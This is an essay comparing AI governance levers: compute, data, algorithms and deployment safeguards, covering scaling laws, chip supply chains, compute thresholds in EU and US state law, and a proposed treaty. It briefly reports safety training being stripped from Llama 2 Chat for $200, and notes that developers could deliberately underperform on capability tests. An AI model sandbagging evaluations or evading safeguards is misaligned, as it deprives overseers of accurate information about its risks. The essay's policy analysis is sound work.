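# Which AI governance levers to prioritise: compute, data, algorithms or deployment safeguards

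## How AI models are made, and where governments can step in

AI governance is the laws, norms, policies and institutions that steer how people develop and use artificial intelligence. Most of the current debate concerns general-purpose models, which are large programs, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, that write text and code, answer questions and operate other software. A lever is a point in the making or use of these models where a government or company can intervene. Three levers apply to the making of a model. They are compute, which means both the computing power a model needs and the specialised chips that supply it; the data the model learns from; and the algorithms, which are the methods that turn data and compute into a working model. The fourth lever is safeguards on the finished product, such as refusals, filters, identity checks and monitoring of users.

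*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) calls data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad", and adds that skilled people have to produce all three and run the training. No government has the staff, money or political goodwill to push equally hard on every lever. Which one to prioritise depends a good deal on how developers build a model.

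### One model from start to finish

Most leading developers publish little about their methods, so it is easiest to see how a model is made by looking at an open one. *K2-Horizon* (2026), published in November by the K2 Team at the Institute of Foundation Models, documents six models together with their data, code, logs and intermediate versions. The largest has about 375 billion parameters, or weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained model. It is competitive with other open models released around the same time and falls short mainly in expert-level science.

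Building an AI model starts with chips and electricity. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by more than 100 independent experts, a leading model requires tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks or months, and building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Some developers own their chips and others rent them from cloud companies. Governments can use the compute lever at this stage, before a model exists, by restricting who buys the chips, requiring cloud companies to know who rents them, or making developers report large clusters.

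Developers next collect training data. The K2 Team assembled web text, code, mathematics, scientific papers and multilingual material, and trained its largest model on 15.1 trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Its pipelines also produced roughly 10 trillion synthetic tokens, which are text generated by software. Developers can remove private information, copyrighted works or dangerous knowledge while they clean and sort the data, and a law on training data would apply at this stage. Synthetic text makes such a law harder to design because it has no publisher or website that could refuse to supply it.

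Algorithms determine how the chips process the data. K2-Horizon's largest model is a "mixture of experts": each layer holds 192 small sub-networks and sends each token through only eight of them, plus one that all tokens share. The model therefore uses only about 23 billion of its parameters at a time, which saves a great deal of computation. Ideas like this spread through papers and code. For example, *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026) describes two fixes for breakdowns in the training of very large models, while acknowledging that nobody fully understands why they work. A government that wanted to control algorithms would have to restrict publication, research or the movement of people.

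Pretraining combines the chips, data and algorithms. The model predicts the next token of a text, the training program compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts the weights slightly, and this repeats over trillions of tokens. This stage uses most of the compute, and outsiders can estimate how much. A common rule of thumb is six arithmetic operations (FLOP) per active parameter per token. For K2-Horizon's largest model, that is 6 × 23.6 billion × 15.1 trillion, or about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, it is about 10^25. Laws that attach duties to a certain amount of training compute rely on calculations like these.

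A pretrained model knows a lot but is awkward to use. The K2 Team trained theirs on another 1.9 trillion tokens of more carefully chosen material, which among other things let it handle longer texts at once. The team then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a checking program scores the result, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. They made five specialist versions this way, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions while knowing when to abstain, and merged their weights into one model in a few minutes. A last round of fine-tuning on worked demonstrations fixed the remaining weaknesses. All of this post-training took 13.3 days.

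Deployment safeguards begin in post-training, when developers teach a model what to refuse. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), on a 688-billion-parameter model, describes reinforcement learning that trained safety alongside tool use and instruction-following. Changes at this stage can take very little compute. *Thomson* (2026), an account of continued training on top of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time), lists a "value re-alignment" stage that used 210 GPU-hours and about 5 × 10^20 FLOP. That is roughly a four-thousandth of the K2-Horizon pretraining estimate, so a regulator who watches only for enormous training runs would miss it.

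A company may use a finished model internally before releasing it, and outsiders know least about this stage. OpenAI's recent figures on its own training include an internal model that is a further step ahead of GPT-6.2, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Filters and identity checks for customers do not affect a model that has no customers yet. A government worried about what a model might do inside the laboratory needs some way to see what is happening there before release, through reports on compute, inspections, or duties on the developer that start when training ends.

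To release a model to the public, the developer builds it into a system. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that adds an interface, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. Deployment safeguards have the widest scope at this stage. Compute is also a lever here, because every answer takes computing power and anyone who wants to run thousands of copies of a model needs a data centre. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to inference, meaning the running of finished models, even though one training run uses far more compute than one answer.

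The people who build on the model come last. The weights of K2-Horizon's largest version take up 758 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and the licence lets anyone use and alter them. Others have already altered DeepSeek's weights. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) covers further training of every parameter in the DeepSeek-V4 models on Ascend hardware, made by the Chinese company Huawei.

### Scaling laws and effective compute

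Compute gets so much attention because of scaling laws. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and colleagues state that in many areas of AI, performance on the training task improves predictably as training compute grows. For language models, performance is measured by "loss", which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next token. The usual form of the law is L(C) = E + A × C^(−α), where L is loss, C is compute, E is the loss that no amount of compute removes, and A and α are fitted to experiments. If α were 0.05, for example, ten times the compute would remove about 11 per cent of the loss above E, and removing 11 per cent of the remainder would take another tenfold increase. Developers use these curves to choose settings in small trial runs before they commit to a large one. The predictable gains have also led them to use far more compute.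 Heim and colleagues put the growth in compute behind notable systems at a factor of 350 million over thirteen years.

The law forecasts loss, which is only loosely tied to what a model can do for a user. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's data as showing that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining, and so that nearly all of the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and from models that reason at length before answering. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) estimates from the same data that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times faster. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), OpenAI's own account of the data, argues that developers should compare their models' losses and use them to inform shared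 safety standards. Mowshowitz likes the idea but notes that losses are hard to compare across model families, because each family uses different data and splits text into tokens differently.

A given amount of compute also buys more each year, because methods improve. The usual way to express this is

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency,

where efficiency is the gain since some base year. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, cite trends of about 4.5× a year for the physical compute in leading training runs and about 3× a year for efficiency. Suppose a leading run in the base year uses 10^25 FLOP. A year later the leading run uses 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP, and with methods three times as good it is worth 13.5 × 10^25 FLOP in base-year terms. Meanwhile a follower who only wants to match last year's model needs about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,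 a third of the original bill. The same arithmetic pushes the frontier up and lets everyone else in behind it. Both rates are rough, and the estimate for compute growth in 2022–2024 had a 90 per cent interval running from 1.5× to 11.8× a year.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) defines the efficiency gain from a new method as a function f(C): if the old method needs compute C to reach a given level of performance, the new one needs C/f(C). Because f can change with C, a method that saves little compute in a small experiment may save a lot in a very large run. A single yearly figure for efficiency gains doesn't capture this variation.

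Data has no term of its own in the equation, but it affects both physical compute and efficiency. Training on more tokens takes more operations, and better data makes those operations more productive. A.X K2 was trained on fewer tokens than its predecessor, in a better mixture, and still stayed competitive with leading open models. DeepSeek reports that a new model with 13 billion active parameters beats an older one with 37 billion on most of its tests, and credits refined data along with better architecture and training. A rule that kept good data from a developer would therefore reduce what it could achieve with the same compute. The equation leaves out the content of the data, though, and someone worried about biological weapons may care more about which papers a model was trained on than about how efficiently it learned from them.

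### Closed and open weights

A closed model stays on the developer's servers, and users send requests to it over the internet. An open-weight model is a file that anyone can download. (Unlike most open-weight models, K2-Horizon was released with its training data and code as well.) The difference is nearly decisive for deployment safeguards. The developer of a closed model can filter requests, close accounts, fix a weakness the day it is found, or withdraw the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall open weights after release, that their safeguards are easier for users to remove, and that people can run them without monitoring.

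Open models weaken the other levers too. A country that cannot buy enough chips to train a strong model can download one and needs only the chips to run it, so export controls lose part of their purpose once a good enough open model exists. Rules on training data hold up better, because whatever the developer left out is missing from every copy until someone adds it back by fine-tuning. Restrictions on algorithms weaken most when the developer publishes its recipe along with the weights, as the K2 Team did. When DeepSeek published its open model, it estimated that the model was about three to six months behind the best closed ones in reasoning. If that is roughly right, a rule that binds only closed developers works for only months before open models catch up.

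Open release still benefits research and people who could never afford to train a large model. Keeping the weights closed also does not fully prevent copying, because a rival can train its own model on the closed model's answers (distillation). But a government should know which kind of release it expects before it decides where to focus its effort.

### Aims, and how to judge a lever

People who favour "controlling AI" often want different things. Some want to know who is building what, while others want to deny a capability to a rival state or a criminal group. Some want to slow development everywhere to give institutions time to catch up. Others worry about misuse, such as a user getting help with a cyberattack or a pathogen, or about loss of control, where an AI system operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

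A lever can suit one of these aims and fail another. Chip export controls are a way to deny capability to a rival, but they do not stop a fraudster with a subscription to an American chatbot. Account monitoring is better suited to stopping the fraudster, but it does not help when a model goes wrong inside the laboratory. Compute rules can also miss small but dangerous systems. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can and took less than 10^23 operations to train, about a hundredth of what a model like GPT-4 needed. A limit low enough to catch every specialised model of that size would also catch many harmless ones. Different aims also call for different compute policies. A register of chips would help a government know who is building what, whereas slowing development might take a large public reserve of compute that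 the government releases or holds back, an idea Heim and colleagues raise tentatively.

A government has to settle its aim first, and then ask whether it can see the thing it wants to govern, withhold it from someone, and measure it. Sastry and colleagues argue that compute does well by these criteria because chips are physical, countable and made by very few firms, while data, algorithms and finished models are easy to copy and share. Some things meet only some of the criteria. For example, the K2-Horizon weights can no longer be withheld, although anyone can inspect and count them.

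Governance levers differ in whom they burden and how heavily. A reporting duty on the few companies that rent out tens of thousands of chips places almost no burden on the public. Requiring a licence for every large training run could shut out new competitors, and close monitoring of computing could expose private and commercial information or give a government too much power. Sastry and colleagues, several of whom worked at OpenAI, recommend exempting small-scale computing from such rules. Levers can also burden researchers in other countries, who lose access to chips or models through decisions they had no say in.

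Compute controls become harder to maintain as training becomes more efficient. If efficiency triples each year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP to train today will take about 10^24 in two years, and a control that holds back a handful of actors now will have to hold back many more. That may be acceptable when the aim is to monitor the few most powerful models, since the leading developers will still need the most compute for as long as scaling improves performance. Compute controls are much less suited to keeping a particular dangerous ability out of everyone's hands, because the control has to last while the compute needed for that ability falls every year.

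## The case for governing computing power first

Sastry and colleagues (2024) made the fullest case for governing compute. In their view, the most severe risks come from the most capable general-purpose models, which take enormous amounts of compute to build. They argue that governments can act on compute more easily than on any other input because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because very few companies supply it. They conclude only that where a government has good reason to regulate the inputs to AI, compute is the best one to regulate. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024) make the same argument in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, but despite the title, they too call compute governance "one option among many for policymakers".

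Sastry and colleagues rated each input and the resulting trained model on the four properties. The ratings are their judgements, not measurements.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Skilled people | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

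### Why chips are easier to control than files and ideas

Compute is excludable, meaning its owner can keep other people from using it. A chip is in one place at a time, and the operations it spends on one customer's job are unavailable to others. Whoever holds the chip can cut off a user by closing an account or, at the extreme, disconnecting the chip from the network. Files and ideas are harder to control because people can copy them without removing the original. Once a thousand people have downloaded a paper, taking it off the website doesn't remove their copies. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Data rates slightly better than algorithms, presumably because a company can keep a private dataset on its own servers, but the company loses that control if someone steals a single copy.

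Compute is easier to detect than data or algorithms because large clusters of chips use a lot of electricity. Sastry and colleagues give the example of a cluster of 20,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. A server with eight of them draws 10.2 kilowatts, so the cluster's 2,500 servers draw about 25 megawatts, not counting storage, networking or cooling. The owner also needs a very large building, planning permission and a grid connection, and satellites can photograph the site. Compute has become harder to hide as the industry has grown. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the AI chips that companies had sold by January 2026 need more than 10 gigawatts, roughly twice what New York City uses.

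Seeing a data centre reveals little about what its chips are being used for. Most large data centres run ordinary software as well as AI, and a determined government could hide one underground or inside another industrial site. AI data centres have also become common, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) indicates that most of the world's AI chips are now used by organisations other than the leading developers. An inspector looking for the next frontier training run would therefore have to distinguish it from a great deal of unrelated AI work.

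Compute is quantifiable because anyone with access can count the chips and look up how fast they are. Sastry and colleagues put an H100's peak speed at 990 trillion operations a second and assume that a training run gets 30 per cent of that. At those rates, the 20,000-chip cluster performs about 5 × 10^23 operations a day and would need about 20 days to reach 10^25 FLOP, roughly the size of DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining. An inspector who knows how many chips a company has, and how long it has had them, can therefore work out the largest training run it could have completed. Data is harder to measure usefully because a token count leaves out what the tokens contain. Skilled people are harder still to measure, since citation counts, for instance, favour older researchers and vary from field to field.

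Even outsiders can measure compute fairly well. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database from a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates shipments from company accounts, prices and press reports. It converts each chip into "H100-equivalents" by comparing peak speeds, and the upper end of most of its 90 per cent intervals is about twice the lower end. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disclosed that the company had shipped 3 million Blackwell-generation chips outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI had estimated 2.54 million, about 15 per cent too few. Such estimates are accurate enough to show which companies have the most compute, but too rough to enforce a limit on any one of them.

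Developers often don't publish compute figures for individual models. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* bases the main finding, given in its title, on the 4,000 most-downloaded open-weight models on the company's platform in May 2026. A government that wants to know how much compute went into a model will usually have to require the developer or its cloud company to report it.

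### The supply chain

Manufacturers make the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use very short-wavelength light to print fine circuits onto silicon. Sastry and colleagues report that only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, supplies these machines, and that they took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Some experts think manufacturers could make high-end chips without EUV, but much less efficiently.

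Foundries use these machines to make chips that other companies have designed. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 per cent of the foundry market for advanced chips, and Samsung had the rest. Sastry and colleagues put the two companies' combined share of the foundry market for all chips at 74.3 per cent. That share has since risen to 78.4 per cent. In the second quarter of 2026 TSMC had 72.5 per cent, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026), and Samsung had 5.9 per cent, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). The Chinese foundry SMIC had 5.4 per cent, after its revenue grew by a fifth in one quarter. These shares include chips for phones and cars, so they are a poor guide to how many AI chips SMIC can make.

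An AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which sits in the same package as the processor and feeds it data. Nvidia's H200 is largely an H100 with more of this memory, 141 gigabytes instead of 80. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. A government that can influence them has a second way to limit or count AI chips, whoever designed them.

The 2024 argument has weakened most on chip design. Sastry and colleagues gave Nvidia over 90 per cent of the market for data-centre AI chips. More recent figures seem to conflict. Huxiu's *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), a Chinese report on Nvidia's competitors, still puts its market share at about 90 per cent, while Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) says it supplies about three-fifths of AI computing power. The difference probably comes from chips that Google and Amazon design for their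 own data centres. Voronoi's *Ranked*, a chart of shipments in the last quarter of 2025, lists 2.96 million H100-equivalents for Nvidia, 976,000 for Google, 226,000 for AMD, 221,000 for Amazon and 132,000 for Huawei. Nvidia's share of that total is 65.5 per cent, or 89 per cent if Google and Amazon are excluded.

More companies are entering the AI chip market. Huxiu reports that Google and Amazon have begun selling their chips to other companies, that OpenAI is developing one with Broadcom, and that about 150 start-ups are working on more than 200 designs. A rule that relied on Nvidia alone, such as a tracking feature in its chips, would miss roughly a third of new computing power. But most of these competitors depend on the same manufacturer, TSMC. Broadcom orders Google's chips there, as Epoch AI explains, and AMD and Amazon use it too. Huawei is the main exception, with about 3 per cent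 of the shipments in Voronoi's chart. A register of new AI chips would therefore work better if it started at the factories that make them.

The finished chips go mostly to a few very large buyers. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. Epoch AI also finds that Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their compute from companies such as Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Cloud companies are therefore a natural checkpoint, because developers get access to the chips through them and they already keep accounts. But Google, which Epoch AI ranks as the largest holder of AI compute, trains its own models on its own chips, so a rule requiring sellers to check their customers would have no outside seller to rely on.

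### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues see three uses for compute. Visibility, which means knowing who is developing and running powerful AI, is the closest to existing practice. A government could require cloud companies to verify the identity of anyone who rents a very large number of chips and to report the largest jobs, much as banks report large cash payments. Cloud companies already bill by the chip-hour, so they know how many chips a customer used and when. They can also often distinguish training from inference without reading any data, because a cluster that serves users has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster mostly reads files stored nearby.

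Allocation means changing who gets compute. The US National AI Research Resource, for example, gives researchers access to computing power that they could not otherwise afford. A government could go further and reserve compute for defensive work, such as finding software vulnerabilities before criminals do. A public reserve of compute could also slow the whole field. In one version that Sastry and colleagues sketch, the reserve buys new AI chips and reviews the evidence on safety every six months. If progress looks too fast, it fills only half of each order and holds back the rest until the next review. The scheme would be expensive because it would raise chip prices and leave the government holding stock that loses value with each new generation of chips.

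Enforcement means using the hardware itself to make people follow a rule. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that exchange data constantly. A manufacturer could build chips that communicate at full speed within a small approved group and very slowly with any chip outside it. A buyer could still run models on these chips but would struggle to assemble a cluster for a huge training run. No such chip existed in 2024. A more speculative idea, similar in principle to the locks on nuclear weapons, is a shared "start switch" that lets a large training run begin only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures.

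Sastry and colleagues disagree among themselves about which of these policies would be desirable, and they present the enforcement ideas as directions for research. Their paper is therefore stronger support for a reporting rule than for remote-controlled chips.

### The dangers, and the limits the authors propose

The most serious objection is that compute governance concentrates power. Whoever decides which training runs go ahead has a veto over a technology that much of the economy may come to depend on. A government could use that veto against its critics, and established companies could lobby for rules that newcomers can't afford to follow. A remote off-switch in every chip would also be a target for hackers or a misaligned AI system. Heim and colleagues concede that "some things are better ungoverned", and they say it is healthy to suspect bias because the paper has co-authors from OpenAI.

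A defender can reply that five companies, answerable mainly to their shareholders, already control most compute, and that regulation adds a second authority to check them. This is a reasonable answer for reporting rules, which give a government information but no say over what anyone trains. It works less well for a compute reserve or a shared start switch, which would give the government a power that no single company has today. As the largest owners' share grows, both sides' arguments get stronger, because a regulator has fewer companies to watch and those companies have more to gain from capturing it.

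Besides reducing privacy, reporting creates security risks. A regulator that collected details of every frontier training run would be an obvious target for spies, and its staff might later take what they know to a rival developer. If the details leaked, they could help other developers catch up, spreading the capabilities that the reporting rule was meant to monitor.

Sastry and colleagues recommend exempting small-scale computing, which would leave nearly all computing untouched. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of high-end chips in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. They would also minimise the information regulators receive. In the best case, a chip would send the regulator a single bit showing whether a job complied with the rules. They would reserve controls on compute for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards, since courts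 and fines can deal with ordinary harms. They also want reviews of the rules at least once a year, protection for whistleblowers, and a right to challenge decisions in court.

A government that wanted to abuse its power over compute could repeal most of these limits. The exemption for small-scale computing is harder to reverse, because tracking every laptop would be impractical. But better consumer chips and training methods will let people do more and more on hardware that nobody monitors. Sastry and colleagues accept this, and suggest using the large, governable clusters to build defences before dangerous abilities reach everyone else.

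### Does the easiest lever come first?

A lever can be easy to use and still miss most of the harm. Suppose a rule on compute works nine times out of ten but applies to only a tenth of the expected harm, while a safeguard on finished models works three times out of ten but applies to half of it. The compute rule prevents 9 per cent of the harm and the safeguard prevents 15 per cent. The four properties affect how often a rule works, but not how much of the harm it applies to.

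Sastry and colleagues expect any serious system of regulation to include rules on deployment, but they think these would fail against the worst risks. One copy of a model runs on relatively few chips, so a government could not find every copy, least of all those stolen by criminals or foreign spies. Some harms can also spread well beyond the place where a model runs, as when a single user asks for the design of a pathogen and sends it around the world. And rules on deployment can miss a model that is still in internal use. In all these cases a government would want to act before the finished model exists, and compute is the most practical sign that someone is building one.

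This reasoning is persuasive for frontier models but fails for models that take little compute to build or alter. Researchers spent $200 and used one GPU to remove the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, an open-weight model from Meta. The altered model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

The comparison with uranium, which Sastry and colleagues use, has the same weak point, because someone who downloads a model's weights can skip the training compute, whereas someone who obtains the design of a bomb still has to find the uranium. Inspectors have still tracked uranium, which is hard to produce, for decades with some success. The AI supply chain looks even easier to police in one respect: some steps in chipmaking have only one company, while between 6 and 59 manufacturers make each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control.

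The case for putting compute first is therefore strongest when the aim is to find out who is training what. A regulator can't test the safeguards on a model it doesn't know exists, and reports from a handful of cloud companies are a cheap way to get that information. If the reports turn out to be useless, the government can easily drop the requirement. Limits built into chips are a much larger commitment because they stay in the hardware for as long as anyone uses it, and they wouldn't restrict models that people have already downloaded.

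## Limits set by the amount of training compute

Governments that want developers to report large training runs usually define "large" with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which legal duties or prohibitions apply. The European Union, California and New York have put such thresholds into law. Some researchers want a treaty that would ban all training above a much lower threshold.

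### Estimating the compute in a training run

The rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token comes from the two steps of training. The model performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, to predict the next token, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. So

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU's threshold of 10^25 and under the 10^26 that California and New York use.

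A developer knows the parameter and token counts before training begins, and a cloud company can check the total compute from the hardware. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at peak speed. A cluster of 20,000 newer H100s, running at 30 per cent of peak speed, would need about 70 days to train the 400-billion-parameter model. Cost also rises with compute. The paper priced 10^25 operations at about $7 million in 2024 and 10^26 at about $70 million, not counting staff or earlier experiments.

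Developers and regulators can still disagree about which parameters to count. For a mixture-of-experts model such as K2-Horizon's largest, the formula gives about 2 × 10^24 FLOP with the active parameters alone. Counting all 375 billion parameters gives 3.4 × 10^25 FLOP, which would put the model over the EU threshold. *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024) criticises the rules for not specifying which count to use and recommends including every expert. But a token triggers no operations in the experts it skips, so a law that limits operations should use the lower figure.

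It is harder to decide whether to count post-training. A recital in the EU's AI Act counts fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data as well as pretraining. Heim and Koessler would count pretraining alone, because scaling laws describe pretraining, fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 per cent, and other companies may fine-tune the same model many times. The choice can determine whether a model crosses the threshold. The formula gives 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining, so another 4 per cent would take it past 10^25. Post-training has also grown. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that by mid-2025 industry observers put it at 10 to 20 per cent of a model's training compute. They also ask whether a run that fails and restarts from a saved copy counts twice, and what happens to the total if a model keeps learning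 after release. Regulators can answer such questions, but two states may answer them differently, and developers have a reason to look for the answer that keeps them under the threshold.

### What the law requires above each threshold

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware from attack. These duties have applied since August 2025. The underlying definition of systemic risk compares a model with the most advanced ones, as the Center for Data Innovation points out. The Commission can change the threshold without a new law, and can designate a model below it that has comparable capabilities. Other duties, such as those on copyright, apply to general-purpose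 models of any size.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses the same figure to define a frontier model. New York's RAISE Act does too, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and amendments to it in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

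Both state laws impose heavier duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York will require frontier developers to file disclosures and report safety incidents, and large ones must also publish and follow a risk-management framework, according to the law firm Davis Polk. The March amendments cut New York's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. California's cap is $1 million per violation, or 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold. None of the three laws limits the size of the models that developers may train.

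Compute thresholds cover a growing number of models. In mid-2024 Hooker found no deployed model above 10^26 and expected the EU threshold to cover only a handful. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast that 165 models would exceed 10^25 and 81 would exceed 10^26 by the end of 2028, with more added each year than the year before. Many developers keep their compute figures private, so any count for late 2026 is an estimate. The number of companies is much smaller, and Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that between five and ten American firms are at the frontier.

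### A treaty that would ban large training runs

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival, wants much lower limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Before a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer would have to show its code, data and a compute estimate to the treaty's technical body. On-site inspectors from both countries would each have to approve the run in writing, and the technical body could halt it later if the model showed worrying abilities. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would not need permission.

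The lower figure is roughly what 16 H100s can do in a week at peak speed. Those chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed that figure by accident. The draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s unmonitored. A cluster of 16 would take two years to reach 10^24 at peak speed, and more than six at a realistic 30 per cent of peak.

A ban at 10^24 FLOP would cover models that are already common. K2-Horizon's largest model took about twice that much compute, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took nearly ten times as much. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had exceeded that threshold by mid-2025. Because many have open weights, the draft doesn't try to stop people from using them, but limits further training of existing models to 10^23 FLOP. That would prevent a major upgrade but still allow developers to change a model's values. *Thomson* describes a "value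 re-alignment" stage that used a two-hundredth of this allowance, which is too little to require approval.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what models can do, but they cap training compute because they argue that nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They set the cap below the level they expect to be dangerous with current methods, to leave a margin for better methods. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, since models under the cap would otherwise keep improving. The technical body could authorise larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made its members scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for a cap below what countries already have. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet.

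Other treaty proposals set very different limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify numbers. Apart from MIRI's, one would ban training above 10^25 FLOP and two above 10^27. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists earlier suggestions as low as 10^21. These limits differ by a factor of a million even though the proposals have similar aims, so it is fair to conclude that nobody knows how much compute it takes to train a dangerous model.

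### Does more compute mean more danger?

Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks this uncertainty undermines the thresholds already in law. She argues that no legislature has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and that the relationship between compute and risk is changing too fast for any fixed number to stay right. For example, Llama-3 8B outperformed Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with under 13 billion parameters rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributes these gains to cleaner data, better post-training and better architectures, which add little to the FLOP count.

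These examples compare model size, not training compute. Developers now train small models on far more text than older scaling laws recommended, so the gap in compute is often narrower than the gap in size. Hooker's broader point still holds. Two models trained with the same compute can pose different risks if only one of them had safety training.

She also doubts that anyone can predict where risk will rise. Scaling laws forecast a model's loss, and they are often fitted to fewer than a hundred models. Coding ability has improved fairly predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. A legislator worried about biological weapons needs a forecast of one particular ability. The 2023 executive order tried to address this with a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A model called xTrimoPGLM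 exceeded it sixfold without clearly posing a new danger. A developer could also have avoided this threshold by keeping biological sequences below half of the training data.

Hooker would instead examine the top 5 or 10 per cent of each year's models, ranked on several measures of risk. That would keep the workload steady and include models already in use. But a developer couldn't know before training whether its model would make the list, because the ranking would depend on what everyone else built that year. The list would also be too short in a year when half the models were dangerous.

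Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a "very crude proxy for risk", because compute correlates only loosely with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. They argue that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to identify models that need a closer look. Evaluations of those models should then determine which safeguards the developer needs. The US Environmental Protection Agency similarly checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration before starting a full risk assessment.

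Compute suits this role because developers and cloud companies can calculate it early and it is hard to manipulate. A developer could deliberately do badly on a capability test, but using less compute with the same methods produces a weaker model. Publishing the threshold also lets companies know whether it applies to them. By contrast, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, by the advocacy group ARI, reports that the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on criteria it has not specified.

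Heim and Koessler's argument works best for duties that place little burden on developers. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a similar case for registration, which takes developers little effort and lets a government know which models exist. If a harmless model exceeds the threshold, the evaluation will show that it is harmless, and the developer loses some time. A dangerous model below the threshold is a bigger problem, because nobody has to evaluate it. The Commission's power to designate smaller models helps only if the Commission finds out about them.

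The filter argument doesn't support MIRI's ban, which would use compute to make the final decision. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) rejects that use of a compute threshold, and Heim and Koessler would base only a few precautions on compute alone, with regulators able to lift any that proved unnecessary. Scher and colleagues support the ban because they think that wrongly allowing a training run could lead to human extinction, while wrongly banning one means giving up its benefits. They consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Readers who put the chance far lower will probably think the ban gives up too much.

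### Compute used after training

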